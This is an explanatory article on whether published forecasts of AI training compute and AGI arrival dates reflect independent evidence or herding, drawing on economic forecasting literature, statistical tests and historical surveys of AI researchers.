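# Consensus and herding in published forecasts of AI compute and timelines

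## What is being forecast, and what herding means

Researchers, companies and forecasting organisations often forecast two quantities when they publish predictions about artificial intelligence (AI). One is training compute, the total arithmetic used to train a model. The other is an arrival date, the year by which the forecaster expects AI to reach a stated level. That level is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work. People in the field call these dates "timelines".

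When several forecasters give similar numbers, readers tend to find the numbers more credible. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reason this way in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND. Surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier AGI dates, and the review argues that the consistency of the shift across independent methods strengthens the signal, although it adds that all the methods have significant limitations. This argument depends heavily on the methods being independent. Agreement between forecasters who work separately is some confirmation of their result, but it is weaker evidence if they use the same data, read each other's work or fear being wrong alone, since any of these can lead them to the same year.

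### Training compute

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2026) defines one FLOP as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of floating-point numbers, the format in which computers hold decimals. Training compute is the total number of these operations used in training, while FLOP/s measures how many a chip performs per second.

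Developers often keep the total to themselves, so outsiders estimate it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that maintains a database of AI models, sets out its methods in Epoch AI's *Estimation*. One method works from the hardware: chip time, multiplied by the chip's peak speed, multiplied by the share of that speed which the training run achieved (typically 30–50% for large runs). For the image model ImageGPT, whose developer reported about 2,500 days of time on V100 chips, the sum is

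2,500 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

The other method counts the operations directly. For a standard language model, the count is about 6 × parameters × training examples × passes over the data. The factor of six is the sum of two operations per parameter on the forward pass through the network and four on the backward pass that adjusts it.

As of mid-2026, the largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of known runs is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 60,000 times the ImageGPT figure. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 246 million hours on H100 chips and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and cost $490 million, but warns that these estimates rest largely on public statements from xAI, "which are often vague". Across its database, Epoch AI attaches a 90% interval of a factor of three either way to "confident" entries, ten to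 "likely" ones and about 31 to "speculative" ones, which include GPT-4. Where a developer reveals too little for either method, Epoch AI infers a language model's compute from its benchmark scores. Two analysts who use this database therefore rely on the same guesses as well as the same facts.

The usual training compute figure also covers only the final training run, so a forecast of it leaves out the rest of a company's computing, such as experiments. Epoch AI argues that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, but thinks GPT-5 probably took more in total once experiments are counted.

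Some forecasters of compute extend a growth rate. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. Over four years, compute would multiply by 256 at the low end of that interval and by 1,296 at the high end, so a modest uncertainty about the rate produces about a fivefold uncertainty about the result. Other forecasters, and Epoch AI as well, project how many models will pass a threshold, such as the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risks".

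### Arrival dates and who publishes them

An arrival forecast may be a single year, a median or a whole probability distribution. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the stated level of AI will exist. Medians suit the subject better than averages, because anyone who gives some chance to AGI never arriving has no average date to report. But a median doesn't show how widely the forecaster spreads the probability. Two people who both give a median of 2032 would make quite different plans if one put 80% of the probability between 2030 and 2035 and the other gave a 10% chance of arrival before 2028 and a 25% chance of no arrival before 2060.

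A year given alone is even harder to interpret, because it may be the median or the most likely year. The most likely year is often earlier than the median, since arrival could be delayed by decades but cannot happen before today. Looser statements give no probability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the developer Google DeepMind, expresses great uncertainty and describes powerful AI systems by 2030 as "plausible". Someone with a median of either 2030 or 2045 could agree with that.

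How much we can learn about herding depends on whether forecasts are single numbers or full probability distributions. *Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts* studies economic forecasts collected by the European Central Bank and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. It finds that infinitely many solutions of its herding model fit a set of single-number forecasts, while full distributions narrow the solutions to two.

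Sarma and colleagues describe several kinds of publisher that forecast arrival dates. Survey teams put the same questions to large numbers of AI researchers and report the median answer. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold pool many participants' predictions and reward accuracy through scores or market prices. Expert panels, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, repeatedly question a chosen group. Model-builders derive a date from explicit assumptions. In 2020, for example, Ajeya Cotra projected when available compute would match estimates of the brain's computing capacity. AI developers publish expectations about a technology they are building, unlike forecasters of rainfall or inflation.

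### The same word for different events

Two forecast dates for AGI can be compared only if they refer to the same event, and often they do not. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions in use. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that can do most economically valuable work. Some forecasting models use a stricter standard, which requires AI to match or beat the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. "Transformative AI" requires an economic or social change as large as the Industrial Revolution, with no comparison to human ability. Shah and colleagues set their level at the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

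Even a single label can have more than one meaning. Sarma and colleagues, who disclose that language models wrote most of their text under human direction, define "high-level machine intelligence" in one place as machines that outperform people at every task. Elsewhere they define it as systems that carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human, which is a much lower standard.

The choice of definition can move a forecast date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for "full automation of labor", a gap of 69 years. Framing the question differently under the same definition can move the answer by another 10 to 15 years.

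Forecast dates can also refer to different stages of the process. A capability may exist in a laboratory well before businesses use it widely, and even longer before it shows up in productivity or employment. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both may be right. Matching dates can also hide a disagreement, which is easier to miss. If an engineer says 2035 and means a laboratory demonstration, while an economist says 2035 and means wide use, a chart of published dates would show them agreeing. But if both expect a ten-year lag between the two events, they disagree by a decade about when each will happen.

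### Four ways to arrive at 2032

Suppose now that Ada, Ben and Cleo use the same definition of AGI and each publish 2032 as their median date for it. They could have arrived at the same date in at least four ways.

The most reassuring explanation is that the evidence is strong. Ada has studied how quickly AI systems are taking on longer tasks, Ben has studied how far businesses have handed work over to them, Cleo has studied the remaining technical obstacles, and each has separately arrived at 2032. In this case, their agreement is valuable evidence. If each forecast is typically off by six years and the errors are unrelated, the average of the three is typically off by 6/√3, or about three and a half years.

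In the second history all three have taken the same growth rate from the same database and put it into similar models. Nobody has copied anybody, and each may have worked with care. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, point out that forecasters who share a starting belief, see the same public information and report honestly should make identical forecasts. But if the growth rate is wrong, they are wrong together. Where σ is the typical error of one forecast and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two, the variance of the three-way average is

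σ²(1 + 2ρ)/3.

At ρ = 0.8, averaging the three forecasts reduces the typical error only from six years to 5.6, so the reader has little more than one forecast. That forecast may still be good if the shared data and model are good.

Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, call this "spurious herding" when investors do it. For example, when interest rates rise and many funds sell shares at once, the funds are responding to the rise and need not be watching one another. Bikhchandani and Sharma regard such behaviour as efficient, and they warn that it may be impossible in practice to distinguish from intentional imitation.

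The third possibility is copying. Ada did the research and published 2032. Ben's rough notes pointed to 2038 and Cleo's to 2044, but both saw Ada's figure, decided that she probably knew better, and published hers instead. All three published forecasts now rest on Ada's research, and readers can't see that the three original views averaged 2038.

The three may instead have shaded their forecasts to protect their reputations. Ada privately expects 2029, Ben 2036 and Cleo 2041, but each publishes 2032, where other people's forecasts already centre, because each thinks being wrong in company will do less damage than being wrong alone. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2013), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, describe this motive among professional forecasters, who may move towards an established consensus "to avoid unfavorable publicity when wrong". Unlike copying, shading leaves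 the forecaster's belief unchanged, so Ben still expects 2036 and might say so in an anonymous survey. Because the three published forecasts reflect what was safe to say, they are no better evidence about AGI than the consensus they repeat.

Real forecasts can mix all four. Someone building a model may use shared data, add some original evidence, check the forecasting platforms, and then adjust the result towards what seems respectable.

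### Herding and anti-herding

Herding means publishing a forecast closer to the consensus (the average or median of the forecasts published at the time) than the forecaster's own evidence warrants. Anti-herding, or exaggeration, means publishing one further from the consensus than that evidence warrants. Closeness alone is not herding, because honest forecasters who have good evidence, or merely the same evidence as others, will also publish similar forecasts.

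Ottaviani and Sørensen make the benchmark exact. An honest forecaster combines what everyone knows with what she alone knows, each weighted by its precision:

honest forecast = w × private evidence + (1 − w) × public expectation, with w = τ/(τ + ν),

where τ is the precision of the private evidence and ν that of the public information, precision being one divided by the variance.

Suppose the public expectation and the consensus are both 2032, and Cleo's research alone points to 2042. If the two sources are equally precise, the weight w on her research is one half and her honest forecast is 2037, so she has moved five years towards the consensus without herding. She would be herding if she published 2034 and anti-herding if she published 2040, even though 2040 is still closer to the consensus than 2042. If the public information is instead three times as precise as her research, w is one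 quarter and her honest forecast is the middle of 2034, so publishing 2034 would be about right. Outsiders can't observe w, so statistical tests for herding have to be indirect. Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati designed the test in *Who herds?* (2006) to hold up when analysts' information overlaps.

Some writers, such as Bikhchandani and Sharma, define herding more broadly, so that an investor herds whenever knowing other people's decisions changes her own, even if the change is sensible. The narrower definition fits published forecasts better. Under it, whether Ben herded when he copied Ada depends on how good his reasons were. If Ada's record gives him strong grounds to prefer her figure to his rough notes, then his evidence, which includes her forecast, supports 2032, and he has not herded. His forecast still adds no information to hers. A whole field can likewise repeat one opinion without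 herding, so whether forecasters have herded is a separate question from how much evidence their agreement provides.

Marinovic and colleagues observe that the most accurate forecaster attracts a disproportionate share of public attention, which can lead forecasters to anti-herd by exaggerating how far their views differ from the consensus. Doing so lowers their chance of being the most accurate, but makes them less likely to share the attention if they are. *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, by Allayioti and Garratt, examined forecasts for nine currencies up to the end of 2024, with 40 to 50 forecasters for a typical currency, and found mixed evidence that leaned towards anti-herding. Pierdzioch, Ruelke and Stadtmann found clear signs of anti-herding, and no herding, in forecasts of housing starts. In Canada and the United States, stronger anti-herding was associated with less accurate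 forecasts, so widely scattered forecasts are no more certain to be honest than tightly clustered ones.

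## How herding can be told apart from shared evidence

Outsiders cannot see a forecaster's private evidence, so economists have worked out what a set of honest forecasts should look like and checked published forecasts for departures from that pattern. Most of their tests require the actual outcome, which is a serious obstacle for forecasts of AGI, but some require only repeated forecasts or a full probability distribution from each forecaster.

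### The pattern of honest forecasts

Marinovic and colleagues begin with a quantity x, such as next year's economic growth, that nobody yet knows. Forecasters share a prior belief about it, a normal distribution with mean μ and precision ν. Each forecaster also receives a private signal s, which equals x plus random noise of precision τ, and the noise in one forecaster's signal is unrelated to the noise in another's. Her honest forecast is the precision-weighted average described earlier:

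f = (νμ + τs)/(ν + τ).

Her private signal again has the weight w = τ/(ν + τ). Marinovic and colleagues allow private signals to represent differences in interpretation, so a signal need not be secret. Two people can interpret the same public reports with different models.

Honest forecasts of the same quantity differ only because the noise differs, and only a fraction w of each forecaster's noise enters her forecast. The dispersion, which is the typical distance between one forecast and the average of many, is therefore w/√τ, or √τ/(ν + τ). The typical error of a forecast is 1/√(ν + τ), which can be much larger. If public information is much better than anyone's private research, honest forecasts will bunch closely around it, and they will all miss by a wide margin if the public information is also poor.

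### Large errors and small differences

A well-known argument that financial analysts herd assumes the opposite, that error and dispersion should be about equal. In *Experts' earning forecasts*, Guedj and Bouchaud compared analysts' forecasts of company earnings between 1987 and 2004 with the earnings the companies later reported. They divided the typical error of the average forecast by the typical dispersion among analysts. The ratio was about 7 for EU companies, 10 for American companies in the S&P index, 20 for Japanese and British companies, and 40 for all the American companies in the sample.

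Guedj and Bouchaud argued that only copying could explain why the analysts' forecasts were so similar and so wrong. They rejected the explanation that the analysts were all competent and used the same information, because the errors were so large. Good information, they argued, would have made the analysts accurate, and ambiguous information should have made them disagree about as much as they erred, giving a ratio of the two near 1.

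Marinovic and colleagues reply that the same combination can appear without any herding, if private signals are imprecise enough. In the model above, honest forecasters produce a ratio of

[1/√(ν + τ)] ÷ [√τ/(ν + τ)] = √(1 + ν/τ).

With ν = 1 and τ = 0.01, the ratio is √101, or about 10, the figure for the S&P companies. Each forecaster knows that her own research is a hundredth as precise as the public information, so she sensibly moves only 1% of the way from the public estimate towards her own. The formula uses the error of an individual forecast, whereas Guedj and Bouchaud used the error of the average forecast. For a large group, using the average changes the expression to √(ν/τ), which is exactly 10 here.

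If the public expectation of a date is typically off by 10 years and each forecaster's own research by 30, honest forecasters will give their research a tenth of the weight. They will differ from the average by about 3 years and miss the true date by about 9.5 years, so their error will be more than three times their distance from the average.

In *How does informational heterogeneity affect the quality of forecasts?*, Gualdi and De Martino (2009) describe the benchmark of 1 as the result to expect from forecasters who are independent and differ fully in information and ability. Analysts who read the same company accounts and news do not meet those conditions.

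The objection is less convincing for the highest ratios. For the ratio to reach 40 without herding, analysts' private research would have to be only about 1/1,600 as precise as the public information, which seems implausible for professional forecasters. But Guedj and Bouchaud found that, a year ahead, analysts did no better than a rule that repeated last year's earnings, so weak private research is a real possibility. A shock after all the analysts have published, such as a currency crisis, can also raise the ratio because it adds to every error and leaves the dispersion unchanged.

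Real herding can produce the same numbers. Curty and Marsili, in *Phase coexistence in a forecasting game*, simulated forecasters who either do their own research or poll a few peers and adopt what they hear. Copying is more accurate than research as long as enough other people do research, so forecasters keep switching to it until the advantage disappears. By then about 98% of them copy, and the ratio of error to dispersion is between 5 and 10. Curty and Marsili thought this fully supported Guedj and Bouchaud's conclusion. The simulation shows that herding could explain the ratios, but so could honest forecasters with poor private signals, so the ratio alone doesn't favor either explanation.

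### Tests that compare forecasts with outcomes

A better test looks at the direction of the errors. Suppose a forecaster publishes f = (1 − α)μ + αs, where α is the weight that she actually gives to her private signal. Marinovic and colleagues show that the covariance between her forecasts and her errors (forecast minus outcome) is

α[να − τ(1 − α)]/(ντ).

This quantity is zero when α equals the honest weight w, negative when she herds and positive when she exaggerates. Cleo's honest forecast in the earlier example was 2037, five years later than the public expectation. If she habitually publishes figures like 2034 in such cases, her high forecasts will on average turn out too low, and her low forecasts too high. Someone who studied enough of her forecasts could detect this without seeing her research.

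Marinovic and colleagues applied the model to 1,318 forecasts of American economic growth that *Business Week* published between 1972 and 2004. Forecasts and errors had a correlation of 0.41. The forecasters gave their private signals a weight of about 0.27, twice the honest weight of 0.13, so they were exaggerating. Their errors had a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points, while forecasts made in the same year had an average standard deviation of 0.84. Anyone who took a ratio of the first figure to the second well above 1 as a sign of herding would have misclassified these forecasters.

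The covariance test needs individual forecasts, because an average of honest forecasts fails it. Each honest forecaster gives the public information the weight appropriate to one person's research. When three forecasters have signals as precise as the public information, the best use of all their evidence would give the public information a weight of one quarter, but the average of their forecasts still gives it one half. For n honest forecasters, the covariance between the average forecast and its error is

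−(n − 1)τ/[n(ν + τ)²],

which is negative whenever there is more than one of them. A researcher who had only the average from each round of a survey would therefore find "herding" even if every respondent had been perfectly honest.

Bernhardt and colleagues devised a test that makes fewer assumptions about how forecasters form their beliefs. It counts how often forecasts above the consensus turn out too high and how often forecasts below it turn out too low. The statistic is the average of the two frequencies:

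S = ½[P(forecast > outcome, given forecast > consensus) + P(forecast < outcome, given forecast < consensus)].

An honest forecaster is equally likely to be too high or too low, whatever the consensus was when she published, so the benchmark for S is 0.5. If Cleo believes 2037 but publishes 2034, her forecast is still above the consensus of 2032, but the outcome will probably be later than 2034. She overshoots less than half the time, so S falls below 0.5. For forecasters who exaggerate their distance from the consensus, S is above 0.5.

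Averaging the two frequencies protects the test against surprises that affect everyone. Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues (2009), in *Do German security analysts herd?*, calculated S for 77,279 forecasts of German companies' earnings. In 1998 analysts were far too optimistic. That year, 86% of the forecasts above the consensus were too high, but only 18.5% of those below it were too low. Their average, S, was 0.523, close to one half. For 1994 to 2005 as a whole, S was 0.583, and it exceeded 0.5 in every year.

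Bernhardt and colleagues also concluded that American analysts anti-herd, meaning that their forecasts overshoot the consensus in the direction of their private information. Guedj and Bouchaud inferred almost the opposite from the same kind of forecasts over an overlapping period. The overshooting test deserves more weight, because shared information and common shocks can raise the ratio of error to dispersion but do not push S away from one half.

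The test still cannot establish a motive. An overconfident forecaster who gives her own research too much weight will look like someone who exaggerates for attention, and an underconfident one will look like a herder. Clements (2018), in *Do macro-forecasters herd?*, identifies another source of false results, which he calls noise, meaning differences between forecasters that don't reflect useful information. For example, if a baseless hunch about long-run growth puts a forecaster above the consensus, it tends to put her above the outcome too, so she appears to anti-herd even if she has never looked at anyone else's forecast. Noise may explain some of the apparent anti-herding among analysts.

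Naujoks and colleagues also caution that an analyst who mostly repeats the last reported figure, with small adjustments, will appear to herd when she is only slow to update. The test can also mislead if the forecasts influence the outcome, as they might if managers steered reported earnings towards what analysts expected.

The overshooting test also needs many outcomes. With a forecasts above the consensus and b below it, the standard error of S is ¼√(1/a + 1/b). With 20 on each side, the standard error is about 0.08, so a true value of 0.583, as in Germany, would be hard to distinguish from the 0.5 expected of honest forecasts. Telling them apart would take about 70 on each side, even if the errors were independent. Many forecasts of a single event are a poor substitute for many outcomes. If the event comes earlier than everyone predicted, all the forecasts above the consensus are too late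 and none of those below it is too early, so S is exactly 0.5 whether or not anybody herded.

### Revisions before the outcome is known

AGI forecasters have no agreed outcome to check their dates against, but many of them revise those dates. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, showed how to use such revisions. If a forecast contains all the information available when it was made, later changes to it must come from news, which nobody can predict. Successive revisions of a forecast of one fixed event should therefore be uncorrelated. If a forecaster lowers her estimate in January and people who know her habits can predict that she will lower it again in July, her January estimate left out information she could have used.

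Real forecasters do badly on this test. Nordhaus ran 51 versions of it on forecasts of economic growth, energy consumption and oil prices, and 50 showed a positive correlation between revisions. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) had earlier examined about 1,200 adjustments made between 1978 and 1982 and found that forecasters absorbed new information slowly. Forecasters also seemed to dislike large, sudden changes, which might look inconsistent, and there were possible signs of movement towards a consensus.

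Slow revision does not require a herd, since a cautious forecaster working alone would show it too. To look for herding more directly, Clements checks whether a forecaster's revision depends on where she previously stood relative to the others:

revision = β₀ + β₁ × (her previous forecast − the consensus she knew then) + error.

A negative β₁ means that the forecaster tends to move towards the consensus. But β₁ will also be negative for honest forecasters if the researcher uses a consensus they could not yet have seen, because it contains other people's evidence that will reach them only later.

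Noise also biases this test, but towards herding, the opposite of its effect on the overshooting test. A forecaster whose last figure was too high by chance will probably come back down next time, which looks like a retreat to the crowd. Running both tests is therefore useful, because if the revisions look like herding and the errors look like anti-herding, noise is a better explanation than either. Clements applied the tests to American forecasts of growth and inflation from 1981 to 2013 and concluded that the results did not support herding.

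Infrequent updating is another possible explanation besides herding, and it is harder to rule out. A forecaster who last studied the evidence a year ago should move towards the consensus when she updates her forecast, because other forecasters have seen newer evidence. Her revision will be predictable, but it will also improve her forecast.

Unlike revisions to forecasts of economic growth, revisions to forecast arrival dates can be both predictable and reasonable. A forecaster who always gives AGI a 7% chance of arriving in the next year, if it has not arrived already, will always have a median a little under ten years away. Her median therefore moves one year later with every year that passes without AGI. Her probability that AGI will arrive before some fixed year also falls for as long as AGI does not arrive. A researcher who has her full distribution can calculate this expected drift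 and subtract it, but one who has only her median usually cannot. Repeated revisions towards earlier dates go against the drift, so they give stronger reason to suspect slow updating than repeated revisions towards later dates.

Each forecaster may also have made only a few revisions. Clements (1997) shows in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* that, in this situation, pooling forecasts of different events can make the revision test more powerful. For AI, that would mean combining a forecaster's revisions across several questions rather than relying on one arrival date.

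### Herding in probabilistic forecasts

Full distributions are useful in another way, because a forecaster who herds may change how uncertain she claims to be. In the model of *Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts*, each expert publishes a mean and a variance. She wants her distribution to be accurate, but she also wants it to stay close to those of the other experts, and a number r between 0 and 1 measures how much she cares about closeness. At r = 0 she is honest. As r rises, the weight on her private signal falls from τ/(τ + ν) to

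(1 − r)τ/[(1 − r)τ + ν],

so the experts' means become too similar. At the same time their stated variances become too large. A confident distribution centred away from everyone else's would leave little probability where the others expect the answer to be, and a wider distribution reduces that gap.

A numerical example in *Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts* can be restated in years. Suppose an expert's research points to 2030 with a typical error of 10 years, and public information points to 2040 with a typical error of about 14 years. Her honest forecast would be about 2033 with a standard deviation of 8.2 years. If r is 0.75, she publishes about 2037 with a standard deviation of 12.5 years. Herding would partly explain why she appears both close to the consensus and modest about her knowledge.

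The model also predicts that the variance of a herding expert's distribution grows with the square of the distance between her private signal and the public information, whereas an honest expert's variance does not depend on her signal. Researchers can look for this relationship before anyone knows the outcome. With only one question, however, they still cannot distinguish between the two solutions mentioned earlier. In a simulation with a true r of 0.10, an r of about 0.31 with more precise private signals fitted equally well. Researchers can determine which solution is right by using several questions on which some experts are better informed than others.

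The researchers applied the model to the European and American surveys and estimated r at about 0.19 on average. The estimates rose from 1999 to 2007, fell sharply in the financial crisis and then rose again until 2019. The evidence that the model has detected herding is modest. When tested on forecasts left out of the estimation, it beat a model without herding on only 45% of the European questions and 56.5% of the American ones.

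This method would need adjusting for arrival dates. The model assumes bell-shaped distributions, but a person who expects AGI in 2070 will often have a wider range than one who expects it in 2030, for reasons unrelated to herding. Unusually wide distributions from people whose dates are earlier than the consensus would be more informative, because distance into the future cannot explain their width.

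A stated variance also needs its own revision test. Clements, Rich and Tracy (2024) point out in *An Investigation into the Uncertainty Revision Process of Professional Forecasters* that a forecaster who learns as an event approaches should expect her variance to shrink. Repeated reductions are therefore normal, and Nordhaus's requirement that revisions be unpredictable does not apply to them.

### The effective number of forecasters

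For a reader who only wants to know how much a consensus is worth, the cause of the agreement may matter less than its extent. If n forecasts are equally accurate and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

forecasts with unrelated errors. Twenty forecasters with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 20/10.5, or about 1.9 independent ones. Adding more people barely helps, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 in this case. Five forecasters with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about 3.6, nearly twice as much as the group of twenty.

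A correlation of 0.5 can arise among honest forecasters. In the model of honest forecasters, the correlation ρ equals ν/(ν + τ), the weight that each forecaster gives to the shared public information. This weight is 0.5 when public and private information are equally precise.

If forecasts have no overall bias and every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, the ratio of individual forecast error to the dispersion among forecasts is 1/√(1 − ρ), whatever produced the correlation. A ratio of 10 therefore implies a ρ of 0.99, which means that any number of such forecasters together provide about as much information as one. Guedj and Bouchaud's figures are good evidence that consulting a second analyst added very little, but weak evidence that analysts copied one another.

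### Which tests suit which AI forecasts

The tests can be applied to three kinds of AI forecast: arrival dates, projections of training compute, and short-range questions, such as the best score any model will reach on a named benchmark by the end of the year. Short-range questions suit the outcome-based tests best because they resolve quickly and in large numbers. Compute projections suit them less well, but better than arrival dates do. Some compute projections concern years that have already passed, but the outcome is often an outside estimate that could be wrong by a factor of three or more. The overshooting test can still work if the estimate is consistently too high or too low, although random errors in it would make herding harder to detect. Compute forecasts might also influence the outcome if companies used them to plan their data centres.

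| Test | Arrival dates | Training compute | Short-range AI questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-to-dispersion ratio | No, without an agreed outcome | Yes, for years that have passed | Yes, as a measure of shared error |
| Covariance of forecasts and errors | No | Only with individual forecasts for several past years | Yes, with individual forecasts on many questions |
| Overshooting statistic S | No, and a single arrival would reveal little | Only if enough projections have come due | Yes, ideally with 70 or more forecasts on each side of the consensus |
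| Predictability of revisions | Yes, after allowing for drift | Yes, where a forecaster revises a projection for the same year | Yes, if forecasters update before the question closes |
| Stated spread against distance from the consensus | Yes, where forecasters publish distributions for the same definition | Yes, where they publish distributions | Only for numerical questions, since a yes-or-no probability has no separate spread |
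| Effective number of forecasters | Only with an assumed correlation | Roughly, from past errors | Yes, from past errors |

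## Whether published arrival dates cluster

People often say that human-level AI is always about twenty years away. If so, forecasts cluster around a distance from the present rather than a calendar year. Evidence on this claim comes from a collection of individual predictions going back to 1950 and from surveys in which researchers have asked nearly the same question several times since 2016.

### Predictions since 1950

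Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI. The predictions came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He used the year a predictor gave a 50% chance, the midpoint of a range, or the median answer of a group of experts. He also had to interpret vague phrases. "Within forty years", for example, means 20 years ahead if it is a range and 40 if it is a deadline, so some of the clustering could come from how he converted predictions to years.

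Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of the 62 predictions labelled "expert" put AI's arrival 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. They also tested whether predictors expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Among the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, 12 fell within five years of the expected death. About nine would have done so if the dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before the expected death to thirty years after it, so this is little evidence that they do.

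The "expert" label was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public dataset had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each person reached the prediction, in which 62 entries read "expert authority". That entry could describe an expert who offered only an intuition, or an outsider who relied on experts. An expert who gave an argument or a model was counted as a "non-expert". Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and three others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with Grace, and the correction removes their finding that experts and non-experts predict alike, though later writers still cite it. The error doesn't affect the share of all predictions that lay 16 to 25 years ahead, which was 34 of 95, or 36%.

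Is 36% a lot? If people spread their dates evenly over the next 75 years, a ten-year window would hold 13% of them. Even spacing is a poor model of guessing, though, because people distinguish 5 years from 10 more readily than 65 from 70. It is more realistic to space the dates proportionally, so that a date 5 to 10 years ahead is as likely as one 10 to 20 years ahead. If all the dates lie between 5 and 75 years ahead, the share between a and b years ahead is then

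ln(b/a) ÷ ln(75/5).

Proportional guessing would put 19% of the predictions in the window from 15 to 25 years, and about twice that share fell there.

For Grace's correction, Armstrong regrouped the predictions by the kind of person who made them and counted how many gave dates 10 to 25 years ahead. This fifteen-year window would contain 20% of dates by chance if they were spread evenly over 75 years, and 34% if they were spread proportionally. The last two columns apply these rates to each group, excluding predictions more than 75 years ahead.

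| Who made the prediction | 10–25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead | Chance share, even spacing | Chance share, proportional spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 18% | 31% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 15% | 26% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 16% | 27% |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 10% | 17% |
| All | 36% | 22% | 16% | 26% |

AGI researchers and futurists chose the window about 1.7 times as often as proportional guessing would produce, while AI researchers in general chose it about as often as chance. The chance shares in the last column are rough. They would all fall by more than a third if the proportional range began at one year instead of five, and AI researchers would then show some clustering too. Armstrong also warned that the data were "incredibly sparse". The twenty-year habit is therefore fairly well supported for AGI researchers and futurists, but doubtful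 for other AI researchers.

Even if the excess at twenty years is real, the predictions still disagree widely. If they are lognormally distributed around a median of 20 years ahead, and 36% fall between 15 and 25 years, then about two-thirds fall between 12 and 35 years. Armstrong and Sotala noted that gaps of fifty years between predictions were common, and took this as strong evidence that experts were predicting badly.

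They also thought it telling that 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern as the rest. This is weaker evidence of a shared error than it looks, because a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date was fairly close to when it was made. Someone who said in 1970 that AI would take 60 years could not be among the failures.

The record contains fewer separate opinions than predictions. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, Muehlhauser (2015) analyzed a cleaned-up version of the collection, with some later analyses added, and found that about 70% of the forecasts came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and people whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. People who talk regularly are likely to share errors as well as insights.

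Judging by eye from a chart, Muehlhauser thought the median forecast had moved out by about one year per calendar year, always staying 10 to 50 years ahead. He suggested that people who have no idea when a technology will arrive tend to answer within that range, because less than 10 years seems too soon when nobody can see a path to the technology, and more than 50 seems overconfident. Armstrong and Sotala reported a more cynical explanation, that a date 15 to 25 years away makes the predictor's work seem relevant but can't be proven wrong during their current career.

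The predicted date can recede without either motive, through the drift described earlier. If the chance of AI arriving is constant at about 3.4% a year, the median stays twenty years away for as long as AI has not arrived. An honest forecaster who learns little from one decade to the next should therefore keep publishing a date about twenty years away.

### Surveys that repeat the question

Collections of published predictions over-represent people who like to publish predictions. Surveys reduce this problem by choosing whom to ask. The earliest survey Muehlhauser mentions is from 1973. Almost all its participants expected human-level computing to take more than 20 years, and they were split roughly between 20 years, 50 years and longer. A poll by Müller and Bostrom, published in 2014, asked the hundred most cited living AI scientists for the year by which they saw a 50% chance of "high-level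 machine intelligence". The median answer was 2050, but the mean was 2072 and the standard deviation was 110 years. A few very distant answers probably account for much of the standard deviation, so it exaggerates how far apart typical respondents were, but the median alone would not show that they disagreed.

The longest series comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences four times. It uses the stricter meaning of high-level machine intelligence given earlier and adds the condition that machines do every task both better and more cheaply than human workers. The fourth survey went out in December 2024, but its results appeared only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives the 50% dates from all four surveys.

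| Survey conducted | Year of 50% chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that a separate team surveyed 296 conference researchers in 2019 and got a forecast of 2060. For six years the forecast stayed at about the same calendar year, so the distance to it shrank by about one year per year. Since 2022 the distance has shrunk by much more than one year per year. If the group had always answered "twenty years", the distance would have stayed constant. The latest distance of 18 years is inside the traditional window, but respondents started at 45.

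*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports predictions from 2,778 researchers surveyed in 2023. The blogger Zvi quotes the method for the arrival date in *AI Impacts Survey*. Grace, Stewart and colleagues combined 1,714 people's answers by fitting gamma distributions, a family of curves often used for waiting times. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of arrival by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. It does not show that most respondents expect these dates, and AI Impacts acknowledges in its own summary that individuals "disagreed a lot".

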